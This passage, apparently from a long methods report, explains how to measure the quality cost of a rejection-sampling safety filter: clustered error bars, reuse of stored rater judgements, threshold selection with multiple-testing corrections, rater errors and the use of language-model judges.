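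Collecting several pairs per prompt can still make sense if prompts take a long time to read. If reading the prompt takes as long as judging one pair, collecting three pairs on each prompt in the example above saves about 16% of the raters' time. Redwood's prompts were only three sentences long, so this would have saved little time, but it might help a developer who tests summaries of long reports. Developers can also collect several pairs so that they can reuse them for other filters.

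When any prompt has more than one pair, the developer must compute the error bars with the prompt as the unit, using a *clustered standard error*. For each prompt, the developer adds up the differences between its scores and the overall average, then squares the total. The sum of these squares, divided by the square of the number of judgements, is the square of the standard error. If most scores on a prompt fall on the same side of the average, their differences add up rather than cancel, and the standard error grows. With importance weights, the developer multiplies each difference by its weight before adding them up, and divides by the square of the total weight instead.

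The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test contains about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts makes the same correction, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method.

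Prompts can also belong to larger clusters. Two excerpts from the same story share characters and a style, so if the sample contains several excerpts from one story, the developer should treat the story as the unit. The developer should also account for unequal numbers of pairs per prompt. In an earlier data set with 4 to 100 comparisons per prompt, Ziegler and colleagues averaged the scores within each prompt first. Otherwise, a prompt with 100 comparisons would have had 25 times the weight of one with four.

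Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the normal approximation fail for clustered questions when data are scarce. A developer who collects 1,000 judgements on ten prompts therefore gets a wide interval and can't rely on its width.

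## Reusing one set of judgements for many filters and thresholds

A direct test compares one filtered system with the base model. If the developer then changes the threshold or retrains the classifier, the filter splits different pairs, and raters have to judge those too. Redwood had four classifiers to evaluate, each with many possible thresholds. To avoid waiting for raters at every setting, Ziegler and colleagues collected one set of judgements in advance and used it to simulate any filter.

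### Simulating a filter on stored pairs

The team collected the judgements without using the filter. For each prompt, they drew an even number of outputs from the base model and paired them. Contractors chose the better output in each pair or marked the two as equal.

An evaluator can test a filter by running it on the stored outputs and keeping those that pass. These outputs have the same distribution as the filtered system's outputs, because rejection sampling returns base-model outputs that pass. Each accepted output's partner is an ordinary base-model output, which may or may not pass, so the stored judgement of the pair already compares the filtered system with the base model.

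With wins, ties and losses scored as before, the estimate for one prompt is

total score of the accepted outputs / number of accepted outputs,

and the estimate of Q is the average over prompts. If both outputs in a pair pass, both count. This invented example has four pairs for one prompt.

| Pair | Classifier score of output 1 | Classifier score of output 2 | Better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.10% | 1 |
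| B | 0.08% | 0.90% | 2 |
| C | 0.15% | 0.30% | 1 |
| D | 2% | 5% | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.20%, the filter accepts both outputs in pair A and output 1 in pairs B and C. These four outputs score 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the estimate is 2/4, or 50%. With a threshold of 0.12%, the filter also rejects output 1 in pair C, and the same judgements give an estimate of 1/3, or 33%.

The method works for any filter that accepts or rejects outputs one at a time, even a classifier that nobody has trained yet. It doesn't work for a new base model or a different temperature, because the stored outputs would then have the wrong distribution.

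The same judgements can also compare two filters directly. The developer uses pairs in which one filter accepts one output and the other filter accepts the other output. In the earlier example with nine sentences, filters A and B each accept three sentences, with none in common. Two ninths of all base-model pairs contain one sentence from each group, and A's sentence wins in five ninths of those pairs. If the two filters accept some of the same outputs, a pair can count in both directions. With several prompts, the developer must divide each prompt's total by the product of the two filters' acceptance probabilities for that prompt, so that every prompt keeps its proper weight.

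### Which pairs need a label

In pair A, both outputs pass at either threshold. One of them wins and the other loses, so together they add one win over two outputs. A tie would add two halves, which is the same. The rater's answer therefore makes no difference. In pair D, both outputs fail and add nothing. Only split pairs can move the estimate away from ½. If s is the score of the accepted output in a split pair, the estimate for a prompt is

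½ + (sum of s - ½ over the split pairs) / (number of accepted outputs).

A threshold splits a pair if one classifier score is below it and the other is at or above it. To study every threshold in a range, the developer can skip pairs whose scores are both below the lowest threshold or both at or above the highest. In the example, only pairs B and C need a label.

A filter splits a pair when it accepts one output and rejects the other. At a prompt where the filter accepts an output with probability a(x) and rejects it with probability r(x), it splits a share 2a(x)r(x) of the pairs. This is 42% if the filter rejects 30% of outputs and 9.5% if it rejects 5%. If prompts are fairly similar, a judgement of a split pair from the stored set is about as informative as one from a direct test. Judging every stored pair therefore takes 1/0.42, or about 2.4, times as many judgements as an equally precise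 direct test of one filter with a 30% rejection rate. The stored set needs fewer judgements than separate direct tests if the developer tests at least three such filters, or at least 11 filters with a 5% rejection rate.

Skipping pairs saves money now, but their judgements will be missing when the developer evaluates a later classifier. A new classifier may reject an output that the old one accepted, and so split a pair that nobody has judged. Leaving such pairs out is a mistake because the remaining judgements would cover only pairs that the old classifier also split, and could miss the rejections that make the new classifier worse.

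A compromise is to store all the texts and send a pair to raters when a filter first splits it. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of outputs at a prompt and therefore splits 32% of pairs. Lowering the threshold until it accepts 75% splits a further 7.5% of pairs, whose outputs had both passed before, so only those need new labels. Later raters should use the same instructions as earlier ones.

### How many pairs to collect for each prompt

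If the filter rejects nearly everything at some prompt, a few pairs may contain no accepted output at all. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected more pairs on difficult prompts. They first estimated each prompt's acceptance probability a(x), which the paper calls r, by drawing outputs until ten had a classifier score below 0.07%. They then set the number of pairs to

M = log(1 - 0.9) / log(1 - a(x)),

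with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 100. Here 0.9 is the target probability of getting at least one accepted output. The table gives the results for three acceptance probabilities, with the formula's value rounded up.

| a(x) | Formula | Pairs | Expected split pairs | Chance that no output passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 4 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 21.9 | 22 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 229.1 | 100 | 2 | 13.4% |

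The formula gives the number of single outputs needed for a 90% chance that at least one passes. Each pair contains two outputs, so using that number of pairs raises the chance to about 99%, unless the minimum or maximum number of pairs applies. At a 1% pass rate, the maximum of 100 pairs still gives an 87% chance.

The table also shows how much of the labelling on difficult prompts is wasted if raters judge every pair. At an acceptance probability of 1%, both outputs fail in about 98 of the 100 pairs they judge, so only about two judgements affect the estimate.

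The 0.07% cut-off is less than half of each final threshold, so most prompts had more accepted outputs at those thresholds than the table suggests. But a prompt that is easy for the classifier used in this step may be difficult for a later classifier, and the prompt would then have too few pairs.

When no stored output passed, the team gave the prompt a score of 0. It also tried assuming that the system returned a row of dots and estimating the quality of those, which gave broadly similar results. Neither choice reproduces the real system exactly. At an acceptance probability of 10%, the simulation finds no passing output 1% of the time, whereas the real system almost never fails in its 100 attempts. At 1%, the real system fails 37% of the time, but the simulation fails only 13% of the time because it has 200 outputs to choose from.

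### The bias with few pairs

The simulated preference rate is also slightly wrong on average, even for prompts where some output passes. Take a prompt with one pair, an acceptance probability of 50% and a split-pair preference rate w of 40%. The true preference rate is

50% × 50% + 50% × 40% = 45%.

Both outputs pass a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then 50%. The filter splits the pair half of the time, and the estimate then averages 40%. In the remaining quarter, both outputs fail and there is no estimate. Given at least one accepted output, the expected estimate is

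(¼ × 50% + ½ × 40%) / ¾ = 43.3%.

The quality cost appears to be 6.7 points instead of 5. Scoring the empty cases as losses would lower the expected estimate to 32.5%.

The error arises because an output is never compared with itself. Suppose the prompt has M pairs and the filter accepts A of the 2M outputs. The partner of an accepted output is one of the other 2M - 1 outputs, of which 2M - A were rejected. Accepted outputs are therefore paired with rejected ones at a rate of (2M - A)/(2M - 1), although the filter rejected only (2M - A)/2M of the sample. This exaggerates the effect of the rejections by a factor of 2M/(2M - 1).

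Leaving out the cases with no accepted output partly offsets this exaggeration, so with one pair the estimated quality cost is too high by a third instead of double the true value. With four pairs, the two effects together make the estimate about 14% too high, and the expected estimate in the example is 44.3%. The exaggeration falls to about 2% with 22 pairs and below 1% with 100. For a filter with a quality cost below one point, like Redwood's, this bias is at most about 0.1 points.

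### An unbiased alternative

A different weight removes the bias completely:

estimate = ½ + (1/M) × sum over split pairs of (s - ½) / (2a(x)).

The filter splits a pair with probability 2a(x)r(x), and in split pairs s averages w(x). The estimate therefore averages

½ + 2a(x)r(x) × (w(x) - ½) / (2a(x)) = ½ + r(x)(w(x) - ½),

which is the true preference rate at that prompt. In the example with one pair, 1/(2a(x)) is 1 and the filter splits the pair half of the time, so the expected estimate is 50% - ½ × 10%, or 45%, as it should be. A pair in which both outputs fail counts as ½ here, so no case drops out.

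This estimator needs 1/a(x), which the developer should estimate from outputs other than the judged ones. If the judged outputs also supplied the weight, it would depend on how many of them passed, and this would reintroduce a bias. The developer can instead draw separate outputs until ten pass, as Redwood did to set the number of pairs. The number of draws divided by ten is an unbiased estimate of 1/a(x). The developer has to repeat this count for every filter and threshold, but it takes only computing time.

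The estimate is unstable when a(x) is small. At an acceptance probability of 1%, the weight 1/(2a(x)) is 50. Even with 100 pairs on that prompt, each loss in a split pair lowers the estimate by 25 points, so three losses and no wins give a preference rate of -25%. Such estimates are correct on average over many prompts, but they make the total noisy.

In the earlier hypothetical mixture of 98% easy prompts and 2% difficult ones, the difficult prompts produce about 70% of the variance when each prompt has one pair. It therefore makes sense to collect more pairs on difficult prompts with this estimator too.

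With at least four pairs per prompt, there is a simpler correction that doesn't need a(x). The developer takes the original estimate for each prompt, multiplies its distance from ½ by (2M - 1)/2M, and counts a prompt with no accepted output as ½. The expected result is

½ + (r(x) - r(x)^(2M)) × (w(x) - ½),

which differs from the true value only by the term r(x)^(2M), the chance that every output fails. In the example with four pairs, it gives 45.04%. The estimate for a prompt also stays between 0 and 100%. The correction doesn't help much with a single pair, where it gives 47.5%, or at prompts where the filter rejects nearly everything. Prompts where the real system would return nothing need a separate calculation under either method.

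### The 48% rule

Redwood used the stored judgements to find, for each classifier, the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate stayed above 48%. The thresholds were 0.0017 for the baseline classifier and the one trained with paraphrases, 0.0018 for the one trained with tool-assisted rewrites, and 0.0021 for the one trained with handwritten examples only. All were less than a twentieth of the 0.05 score that contractors had to get below when they wrote text to fool the classifiers.

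According to an appendix on training, the same four values come from a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the section on thresholds describes the 48% rule, and a footnote states that the final experiment used this rule instead of the divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues write that they aimed for a preference rate of around 49%. With a lower limit of 48%, this implies that the interval from the stored judgements extended about one percentage point either way. A larger set of judgements would have narrowed the interval and might have allowed a stricter threshold. The chosen threshold therefore depends on how much data the developer has as well as on how the filter affects quality.

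### Why a search makes the result look too good

Because every estimate contains some random error, a developer who tries many filters on the same judgements and keeps the one with the best result will usually overestimate that filter's quality. Suppose that 20 filters have the same true quality, that their errors are independent, and that each estimate has a standard error of half a point. The best-looking filter will then seem about 0.9 points better than it is, on average. If the filters all lowered quality by one point, the best-looking one would appear to lower it by only about 0.1 points.

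A search for a passing result has the same problem. Suppose that all 20 filters have a true preference rate of exactly 48%. Each has only a 2.5% chance of producing an interval that lies wholly above 48%. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 - 0.975^20 = 40%.

Reusing judgements for several thresholds of one classifier is less of a problem than reusing them for unrelated filters, because neighbouring thresholds split mostly the same pairs and so share most of their errors. The shared errors also make the estimated difference between two neighbouring thresholds more precise than either estimate alone. But searching over several thresholds is still more likely to turn up a good result by chance than testing only one.

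Quality can fall and then recover as the filter becomes stricter, so it may cross the lowest acceptable level more than once. Suppose a base model writes a good, a middling and a poor sentence equally often, and the classifier gives the good sentence the highest injury score and the poor one the second highest. A filter that rejects only the good sentence has a preference rate of 33%. A stricter filter that also rejects the poor sentence always returns the middling one and has a preference rate of 50%. In real data, random error can produce a similar dip and recovery even when the true quality falls steadily.

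The simplest remedy is to choose a threshold using the stored judgements, then evaluate only that threshold on new prompts with new judgements. The new data had no influence on the choice, so the ordinary confidence interval is valid. This test also needs fairly few judgements, because raters judge only the pairs that one filter splits. But if the filter fails and the developer tries other thresholds on the same new data until one passes, the bias returns.

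Redwood's fresh test gave preference rates at or slightly above the target of around 49%, so it shows no sign of serious selection bias. One reason may be that the team used the stored quality judgements only to set the threshold. It had trained 25 versions of each classifier and chosen among them by how many injuries they missed. The simulation also tends to overestimate quality losses, which may have offset some of the optimistic bias from searching for a threshold.

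### Searching with a guarantee

If the developer can't run a fresh test, they can correct for the number of thresholds during the search. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives each threshold a hypothesis to reject, which here is that the preference rate is no higher than 48%. A threshold passes if its hypothesis is rejected. The method tests every threshold in a list and limits the chance of even one false pass to a chosen level, such as 2.5%. The developer may then use any threshold that passes and can choose among them with the same data, for example by taking the one with the fewest missed injuries.

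The *Bonferroni correction*, the simplest way to limit false passes, divides the permitted error by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test has a permitted error of 0.125%, so the lower limit lies 3.0 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.96. This widens an interval of one point to about 1.5 points.

*Fixed sequence testing* avoids this penalty if the thresholds have a natural order. The developer starts with the most lenient threshold, where the filter rejects almost nothing and quality is almost certainly acceptable, then tests stricter thresholds one at a time and stops at the first failure. The developer must set the order before anyone looks at the judgements. The two rules give different answers in this invented example.

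| Threshold | Lower end of the interval for Q | Above 48%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.1% | Yes |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | Yes |
| 0.3% | 47.9% | No |
| 0.2% | 48.1% | Yes |
| 0.1% | 46.8% | No |

Redwood's rule selects 0.2%, the strictest threshold that passes. Fixed sequence testing stops at 0.3% and selects 0.5%.

Because the procedure stops early, every test can use the full error rate. Suppose that 0.3% is the first threshold in the list at which quality is too low. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it approves 0.3%, and a valid test does this at most 2.5% of the time. Later thresholds add no further risk. This argument doesn't require quality to fall steadily. If quality recovers after a dip, the procedure misses the good thresholds beyond the dip, but it doesn't approve a bad one more often.

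A developer with four classifiers can run a separate sequence for each and divide the permitted error by four. The lower limit then lies 2.5 standard errors below each estimate.

These guarantees also depend on the test used at each threshold. With 5,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1, gives a lower limit 1.9 points below the estimate. For a filter that rejects 30% of outputs, the normal approximation gives a limit only 0.76 points below. Most of the difference is because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the many pairs that score exactly ½. A version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the measured variance gives a limit 1.35 points below. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow tests based on the normal approximation, whose guarantee is only approximate. With thousands of prompts that seems a reasonable choice, provided that each prompt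 counts as one observation however many pairs it has.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* is a related method with a weaker promise. As Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, describes it, the developer has n examples, each with a loss between 0 and 1 at every setting, and chooses the smallest setting for which

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

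The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next example. The method keeps the expected loss on that example at or below the target, averaged over all the data sets the developer might have collected. For a filter, the loss would be one minus the preference score, and the target would be 52%. The chosen thresholds would then have a preference rate of at least 48% on average, but the rate for any one threshold could be lower. *Learn then Test* instead limits how often the chosen threshold is bad.

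The original guarantee also requires the loss to change in only one direction as the setting changes. Angelopoulos warns that the method can "fail arbitrarily badly" otherwise, and the example with three sentences shows that output quality doesn't meet this requirement. The new guarantees depend instead on stability, which is how much the result would change if the developer added or removed one example. For a general loss on a fixed list of settings, Angelopoulos proves that the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount roughly proportional to 1/√n. With 5,000 examples and 21 settings, this amount is about 3.2 percentage points, so the general bound is too loose for Redwood's margin of 2 points.

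### Recent uses on language models

Most recent applications control how often a language model is wrong, and some naturally meet the requirement on the loss. *SAFER* (2025) draws several answers to a question and removes the uncertain ones, using a threshold set by conformal risk control. It limits the chance that filtering removes every acceptable answer, and a more lenient threshold can never increase that chance.

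The error rate among accepted answers is harder to control. A stricter filter may raise it if most of the additional answers it removes are correct. *LEC* (2025) chose the most lenient threshold whose observed errors met a limit. In one test with a target of 5%, the error rate averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits of the data. But *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which this rule exceeds its target, even though all the data are independent draws from one distribution. Good average results on a few data sets don't show that the rule is valid in general.

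Redwood's rule also scans all thresholds and takes the most extreme one that passes. It is stricter because the whole confidence interval must pass, but an interval calculated for one threshold doesn't account for the search across many.

Wang and colleagues start instead from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, and search only a short distance beyond it. The permitted distance depends on the starting threshold's safety margin. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and the starting threshold accepts half of all answers with a 6% error rate. With 1,000 examples, one version of the method can then accept at most 20 more of them. In experiments on three sets of questions, the method accepted more answers than the starting threshold, but only slightly more when the safety margin was small.

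A long list of thresholds can also make a bound looser. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters false claims from a model's descriptions of images, using 400 images to set the threshold. It allows for up to 20,000 thresholds, because every claim's score could be one. The bound would be 10% for a single threshold and 12.8% for 20, but it rises to 17% when it has to hold for all 20,000. A developer should therefore test a short list of thresholds, or test them in a fixed order.

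Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested 200 thresholds in a fixed order on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. The procedure goes from strict to lenient, because the strict end is the safe one here, and stops at the first failure. Out of 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, it found an acceptable threshold in 51 using Hoeffding's inequality, 72 using Bernstein's and 80 using a more adaptive test. Many of the others failed because the model's error rate started far above the target.

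None of these guarantees covers a change in the prompts. When Kotte applied thresholds from one data set to another, 14 of 16 exceeded the target error rate. A threshold that passed on fan fiction could fail on news reports. The developer would then need to collect new judgements on news reports, or at least reweight the existing ones if the stored prompts include enough similar ones.

A guarantee about errors also does not guarantee quality. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that removing doubtful claims from an answer often leaves it incomplete or unhelpful. A developer who sets a threshold by its error rate still needs to compare the filtered outputs with the unfiltered ones. For most filters, it is easiest to try as many settings as needed on stored judgements, then test the chosen setting once on fresh judgements.

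## Human raters, their errors, and model judges

The calculations so far assume that a rater's answer reflects which output readers prefer. If raters skim the texts or misunderstand the question, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Careless rating also makes the quality cost look smaller, which favors the filter.

### Instructions to the raters

Redwood's contractors had a detailed standard for injuries, with a shared document of edge cases, but only a few bullet points and 30 examples for quality. Ziegler could not remember the exact wording when Filan asked. Shlegeris had described a better output in *Redwood Research’s current project* as one that is more coherent, reasonable and thematically appropriate.

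These criteria can favor different outputs. "She asked him to wait" is a coherent way to continue Mara's story, but the sentence about the sparks fits a sword fight better. A rater who checks only grammar and coherence will find most outputs equally good and report almost no quality cost, while one who looks for a lively story may report a larger cost from the same pairs. Ziegler's argument that consistency matters more than the exact standard is reasonable for comparing four classifiers. But the size of the cost still depends on the instructions, so a developer should publish them word for word.

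In the final test, Ziegler and colleagues discouraged the two tie options, "Equally Good" and "Equally Bad". If raters who see no difference pick an output at random instead, the average stays the same but the noise grows. For example, if 20% of split pairs are real ties and raters guess on all of them, the test needs about 25% more judgements. Worse, raters reluctant to declare a tie could choose by a superficial cue, such as length. If the filter tends to reject longer sentences, this would change the measured quality cost.

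Offering two kinds of tie is also useful because many "Equally Bad" answers would suggest that the base model was too weak for the test to reveal much, which was one of Ziegler's worries.

### The audit of 100 comparisons

Redwood required new labellers to match its staff's answers on ten test examples before labelling texts for injuries, and staff audited some of the later labels. Labellers did not know where a text came from. Two people labelled each of the 100,033 examples in the main safety test, and they disagreed on only 391. If each had marked 2.4% of the examples as injuries at random, they would have disagreed on about 4,700.

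There are no such figures for the quality comparisons. After the paper came out, a reader asked publicly how the team knew that contractors hadn't answered at random or misunderstood the task, and whether contractors agreed with each other. Ziegler, writing as dmz, replied that Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, had run internal audits on all the quality data. The team had also checked 100 random comparisons from an earlier round and disagreed with five. In four of those five, either the team or the contractor had declared a tie, so the contractor picked the output that the team thought worse in at most one case. Another ten comparisons seemed borderline. Ziegler had no figures for agreement between raters but said they would be useful. In a case study of its work for Redwood, Surge mentions a project on whether the filter degrades text quality but does not describe its audits.

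The check rules out the worst case, in which contractors answered every pair at random. They would then have disagreed with the team on about 45 of the 90 pairs left after excluding the ten borderline ones, but they disagreed on only five. At the upper end of a 95% interval, five disagreements are compatible with at most about a quarter of the answers being random. If we count only the one possible reversal, the limit falls to about 12%.

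But these comparisons came from an earlier round, not from the final test. Ziegler also didn't mention whether the team members formed their own opinion before seeing the contractor's answer. Finding an answer reasonable is easier than arriving at it independently, so this kind of audit should hide the original answers.

### Random answers make a filter look harmless

Suppose that raters answer a share g of the split pairs at random and judge the rest carefully. Random answers favour the accepted output half of the time, so the measured split-pair preference rate is

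(1 - g)w + g/2.

Its distance from one half is (1 - g)(½ - w), and since C = R(½ - w),

measured cost = (1 - g) × true cost.

If half of the answers are random, a true cost of 0.7 points is measured as 0.35. Raters who misread the question and pick the worse output reduce the measured cost twice as much as the same number of raters answering at random. If a share h of the answers is reversed this way, the measured cost is (1 - 2h) times the true cost, so reversing a quarter of the answers has the same effect as making half of them random.

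Careless measurement makes a real difference harder to detect. Most experiments try to prove that a difference exists, so researchers have good reason to measure carefully. In a non-inferiority test, the developer hopes for a small difference, and careless measurement helps to produce one. The table shows a filter that should fail because its true quality cost is 2.5 points and the margin is 2 points. The rejection rate is 30%, and the test uses 5,000 prompts.

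| Share of random answers | Average measured cost | Chance that the filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 points | Less than 0.1% |
| 25% | 1.9 points | 5% |
| 50% | 1.25 points | 49% |
| 75% | 0.6 points | 94% |
| 100% | 0 points | 99.9% |

If the answers were entirely random, every filter with this rejection rate would almost certainly pass, however much damage it did. Collecting more judgements makes this worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value.

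Redwood's results have some room for error. The least favourable of its four intervals, for the classifier trained with paraphrases, reaches a quality loss of about 1.5 points. Dividing by 1 - g corrects this limit for random answers, and the result stays within the team's 2-point margin if fewer than about 23% of the answers were random. The audit makes a larger share unlikely if the earlier round was typical, but it would not support a much stricter margin.

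If readers are divided about a pair or don't care, an unpredictable answer correctly reflects their preferences. The bias comes only from random answers to pairs where attentive readers would lean one way.

### Control pairs

To find out whether raters are paying attention, the developer can mix in pairs with a known difference in quality. One output might be an ordinary continuation and the other a continuation of a different story. If careful readers choose the better output with probability k and the contractors choose it with probability m, then

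1 - g = (m - ½)/(k - ½).

Suppose careful readers get 95% of the control pairs right and contractors get 86%. Then 1 - g is 36/45, or 80%, and a measured quality cost of 0.7 points corresponds to a true cost of about 0.9. With 200 control pairs, the contractors' rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the share of random answers could be as high as 31% and the corrected cost about 1 point. It is safer to set a minimum score for the control pairs before the test and treat the whole test as invalid if the raters fall short.

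A rater who skims can pass obvious control pairs by noticing a sentence from the wrong story, but may miss that one of two sensible sentences is duller. With a rejection rate of 30% and a margin of 2 points, raters have to detect a preference of only 56.7% for the rejected output. In drug trials, the ability to detect a difference of the relevant size is called *assay sensitivity*.

The developer can test for it with harder control pairs. A group of careful readers first judges ordinary pairs, and the developer keeps the pairs on which about 60% of the readers chose the same output. Contractors should then favour that output about 60% of the time. Around 260 judgements give a 90% chance of telling such a preference from an even split. The developer should check the 60% figure with a second group of careful readers, because choosing pairs by their results tends to exaggerate the preference.

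### Order, blinding and repeated ratings

Raters may favour whichever output they see first. If the software always showed the filtered output first and raters chose the first output in 55% of close comparisons, w would rise by about 5 points. With a rejection rate of 30%, the measured cost would fall by 1.5 points, more than twice the cost Redwood found. Showing the outputs in random order removes this bias from the average.

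A few pairs in which both outputs pass the filter can be used to check whether the order was random. The filtered system should win half of these pairs. A different result suggests that its outputs appeared first too often, that raters could recognise them, or that the two systems drew their outputs differently. A 50% win rate isn't evidence that raters paid attention, because random answers also average 50%.

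Randomizing the order doesn't completely remove the effect of position bias, because a rater who picks the first output without reading has in effect answered at random. If raters choose the first output in 55% of randomly ordered pairs, that is consistent with giving 10% of their answers by position alone, which would make the measured quality cost 10% too low. The developer can calculate how often raters choose the first output from the split pairs in the main test, without collecting more ratings. With 1,500 split pairs, this rate is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

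Raters should also not know which output the filter accepted or what the filter is meant to block. Otherwise they may prefer the harmless output because it is harmless. Perfect blinding is impossible, because someone who has spent weeks labelling injuries may guess why one of the two sentences describes a wound. This problem affects few of Redwood's pairs. Injuries made up 2.4% of outputs and the filter rejected about 30%, so only about 8% of split pairs contained an injury.

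Repeated ratings can supply the agreement figures that Redwood lacked. Suppose that two people rate the same pair independently, with no ties, and that each gives a random answer with probability g. Their agreement above chance then shrinks by the square of 1 - g:

2 × measured agreement - 1 = (1 - g)² × (2 × careful agreement - 1).

If careful readers agree on 70% of pairs, raters who answer at random half the time agree on only 55%. Low agreement can also mean that careful readers have different tastes, so the agreement rate is most useful alongside control pairs. Rating 200 pairs twice measures the rate to within about 6 or 7 percentage points.

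A developer that collects several ratings for each pair should average them rather than keep the majority answer. Majority voting suits questions with a correct answer, such as the injury labels for which Redwood called in a third labeller, but for preferences it changes the quantity being measured. If 60% of readers prefer the rejected output in every split pair, a majority of three prefers it 64.8% of the time, and with a rejection rate of 30% the quality cost appears to be 4.4 points instead of 3.

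### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a language model which output is better, a method called *LLM-as-a-judge*. It costs very little and isn't affected by fatigue, but it measures the model's verdicts instead of people's preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared the two on a large set of chatbot comparisons. The verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of the human preferences, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement comes from the human preferences, which the paper describes as noisy.

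A model judge can understate or exaggerate the quality cost, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which. If the judge contradicts people equally often whichever output they prefer, its errors work like random answers. A judge with 68.34% agreement would then shrink every cost to 37% of its true value, so 0.7 points would appear as 0.26. But a judge that always picked the more popular output would exaggerate the cost. If 60% of readers preferred the rejected output in every split pair, this judge would choose the rejected output every time. With a rejection rate of 30%, the cost would then appear to be 15 points instead of 3.

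Researchers have found several systematic biases. *Metric Match* (2026) lists a preference for outputs in a certain position, for longer outputs, and for the judge's own writing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds sensitivity to the wording of the judge's instructions. How much each of these matters depends on the filter:

- Position bias is easy to deal with, because the developer can ask about every pair in both orders and average the answers.
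- A preference for length is more troublesome. A longer output has more chances to contain something that the filter rejects, so accepted outputs may be shorter on average, and the judge would then exaggerate the quality cost. Some benchmarks use a regression to remove the effect of length.
- A preference for its own writing should mostly cancel under rejection sampling, because the same base model wrote both outputs. It would matter if another model supplied the replacement.

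Judges that accept or reject single answers have other problems. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which such judges rejected fewer than 25% of bad answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge accepted too much when most of the examples in its instructions were acceptances, but did not become too strict when most were rejections. Results also varied more between draws of examples than between the conditions under study. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four draws. It didn't test judges that compare two outputs, which must choose one and can't accept both.

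Developers train many language models to avoid harmful content, so a model judge may favour the harmless output in a pair even where readers don't. These papers don't measure this bias, which may be the most dangerous one for filters. Suppose a judge always picks the harmless output in split pairs with an injury, readers are indifferent in those pairs, and the judge matches readers in all others. With Redwood's figures, 8% of split pairs would shift by 50 points, which would raise w by 4 points and lower the measured cost by 1.2 points. A filter with a true cost of 0.7 points would then appear to improve the stories. A judge might also favour refusals. The developer can only detect these biases by comparing the model's verdicts with people's on the filter's own split pairs.

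### Combining many model judgements with a few human ones

A biased judge can still make a human sample more precise. The developer asks the model about all n split pairs and asks people about a random k of them. The combined estimate of w is

average human score on the k pairs - α × (average model score on the k pairs - average model score on all n pairs).

The bracket uses the model's judgements to measure whether the k pairs happened to be unusually favourable to the accepted outputs, and the estimate corrects the human average for this. Because the k pairs are a random sample, the bracket averages zero, so for any fixed α the correction adds no bias. A model that always overrated accepted outputs by 20 points would do so in both averages, and the error would cancel.

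Suppose people judge 500 pairs and prefer the accepted output 46% of the time. The model picks it in 52% of the same pairs but in only 50% of all 10,000. With α at 0.6, the estimate is 46% - 0.6 × 2%, or 44.8%. If the rejection rate is 30%, the quality cost is 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 from the human answers alone and zero from the model's answers alone.

This technique is called *control variates*. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, applied it to win rates between language models. The best choice of α is the covariance between the human and model scores divided by the variance of the model scores. If ρ is the correlation between the two and V is the variance of a human score, the variance of the estimate is then

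(1 - ρ²)V/k + ρ²V/n.

The developer can make the second term very small by having the model judge more pairs. The combined method then needs only 1 - ρ² times as many human judgements as before, so it saves at most a fraction ρ² of them. In practice the developer has to estimate α from the same human answers, which introduces a slight bias. This bias was negligible when Zhou, Song and Zanette simulated 1,000 evaluations for each sample size.

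A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number of human labels needed by at most 36%. The earlier plan for a filter with a rejection rate of 30%, a true cost of 0.7 points and a margin of 2 points required about 1,040 human judgements of split pairs. Adding model judgements reduces this to about 670 if their number is unlimited, or 690 if the model judges 10,000 split pairs. Skipping the pairs in which both outputs pass had already cut the number by 91%, from 11,600 to 1,040, without any assumption about how well a model predicts human taste.

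A correlation of 0.6 is optimistic, too. If people and the model each choose each output about half the time, with no ties, the correlation is twice their agreement rate minus one, so a correlation of 0.6 requires 80% agreement. GPT-5.2's 68.34% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13%.

### Measured savings

Zhou, Song and Zanette measured savings of about this size using human preferences from Chatbot Arena and from MT Bench, a smaller set of comparisons between six models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and three *reward models*, which give each answer a numerical score. They converted the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted preference. The table shows the share of human labels saved, averaged over pairs of models with at least 100 labels.

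| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

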